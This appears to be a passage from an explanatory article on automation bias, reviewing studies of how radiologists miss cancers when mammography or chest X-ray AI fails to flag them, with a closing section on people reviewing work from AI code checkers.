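The two groups were made up of different readers, so some of the gap between them may reflect differences in skill. Both groups also knew they were taking part in a study, and half the cases contained a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The software gave false alarms as well as missing cancers. Programs of that generation marked many harmless features, and readers learned to dismiss most of the marks. The readers relied on the absence of marks even though most marks were wrong, which counts against the idea that frequent false alarms keep people from trusting a tool when it marks nothing.

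*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decision Makers* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), a later analysis, examined how the software's effect differed between readers. It used data from a trial in which 50 readers each examined 180 cases both with and without the software. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised detection of 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. Averaging over all readers and all cancers would hide both effects. The loss among the best readers gives reason not to assume that expertise protects people, although six readers are too few to show how common the problem is.

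### Radiologists and newer AI

Current AI systems miss far fewer cancers than the software of 2004, but radiologists may still respond to a miss in the same way. To study these rare misses, researchers often make up the AI's output and tell radiologists that it comes from a real system.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists examined the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session, and in the other three the supposed AI gave wrong results for 12 patients, with eight false alarms and four misses. The researchers also varied whether radiologists believed the AI's result would stay on file and whether the AI outlined the suspicious area.

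| Session | Missed the abnormality when the AI missed it | Ordered a needless scan when the AI gave a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with outline | 20.7% | 80.5% |

(The first row gives the error rates for the same patients without any AI.)

Radiologists almost never missed these four abnormalities when they first worked on their own, but an AI that called the X-rays normal later led the same radiologists to miss between a fifth and a third of them. Unlike the cancers in the 2004 study, these abnormalities were not hard to find.

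Radiologists overlooked fewer of the abnormalities the AI had missed when it outlined its findings, even though it could not outline those abnormalities. Perhaps seeing what the AI had reacted to made its judgement seem easier to question. The experiment is too small to settle this, since six radiologists each judged only four such abnormalities per session, making 24 decisions in total. The session without AI always came first, so tiredness with the same X-rays might also have affected the results, although familiarity should have made the abnormalities easier to find.

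*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion, though the most experienced were less affected. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced about 45%. The wrong suggestions included categories that were too high as well as too low, so these figures combine responses to misses and false alarms.

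An eye-tracking experiment suggests that a good AI may lead radiologists to search less of the breast. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers et al., 2025), 12 radiologists examined 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half the mammograms showed a cancer. The AI gave each examination a score and marked suspicious regions, which could include healthy tissue. With its help, radiologists were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked longer at the cancers, but their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%.

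One would expect this pattern from a sensible division of attention, and on average it helped. If it also has a downside, radiologists would miss more cancers outside the marked regions. An experimenter could measure this by comparing how many cancers the same radiologists found with and without AI, counting the cancers the AI marked separately from those it did not.

### What large screening studies can show

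Screening programmes now use AI for hundreds of thousands of women, so even rare misses add up. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for known differences.

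The German AI labelled examinations it scored as clearly normal, and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass one it scored as highly suspicious. About 5% of the alerts (204 of about 4,000) led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists had not stopped looking at the images the AI had labelled normal, since they referred some of those examinations for further discussion, which led to 20 more diagnoses.

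Radiologists caught those 20 cancers that the AI missed, but calculating their catch rate also requires the number that both overlooked. Radiologists would have caught 80% of the AI's misses if that number were 5, but only 25% if it were 60. Most cancers that both overlook are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, months or years later.

Randomised trials can count these later cancers and compare programmes fairly, but their main results still combine the cancers AI finds with those it misses. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers, and radiologists' detection of the other 10% falls by 25 percentage points because the AI doesn't flag them, as in the 2004 study. The programme then misses another 2.5% of all cancers. AI would offset this loss by raising detection of the cancers it flags by 2.8 percentage points. A trial could therefore show a clear benefit from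 AI even if radiologists had become much worse at finding the cancers it misses.

Having fewer readers can also reduce detection in a way that looks like complacency. European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, and some use AI to replace one of them when the risk seems low. If each reader would independently find half of the cancers the AI misses, two readers would find 75% of them. Removing one reader therefore lowers detection from 75% to 50%, even if the remaining reader is as careful as before.

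Researchers could separate these effects with data that trials already collect. They would run the AI afterwards on the mammograms from the group screened without it and identify the cancers it would have missed. Random assignment makes these cancers comparable with those the AI missed in the other group. The difference in how many the radiologists found would show the combined effect of the AI's failure to flag them and the change in staffing. Comparing women who had the same number of readers would help to separate the two.

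### Other AI checkers

Tools that review computer code or check documents put people in a similar position, because a line without a comment can look approved. But these tools also flag things that are correct, so they are seldom miss-only. The experiments with planted errors and silent defects described earlier differ somewhat from this situation. The experts who reviewed AI scores for teaching videos could question a score for every video, whereas a code checker that misses a bug leaves no comment for the reviewer to examine. The programmers were supervising an AI agent that had done the work itself.

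In a test closer to the mammography experiments, researchers would plant bugs that a code checker can't detect, compare reviewers with and without the checker, and record how long each group spent on the lines it doesn't flag. If reviewers with the checker found fewer of those bugs in the same time, the lack of warnings was probably affecting their judgement. If they found fewer but also spent less time on those lines, they might just be putting their effort elsewhere, and the value of what they found there would matter too.
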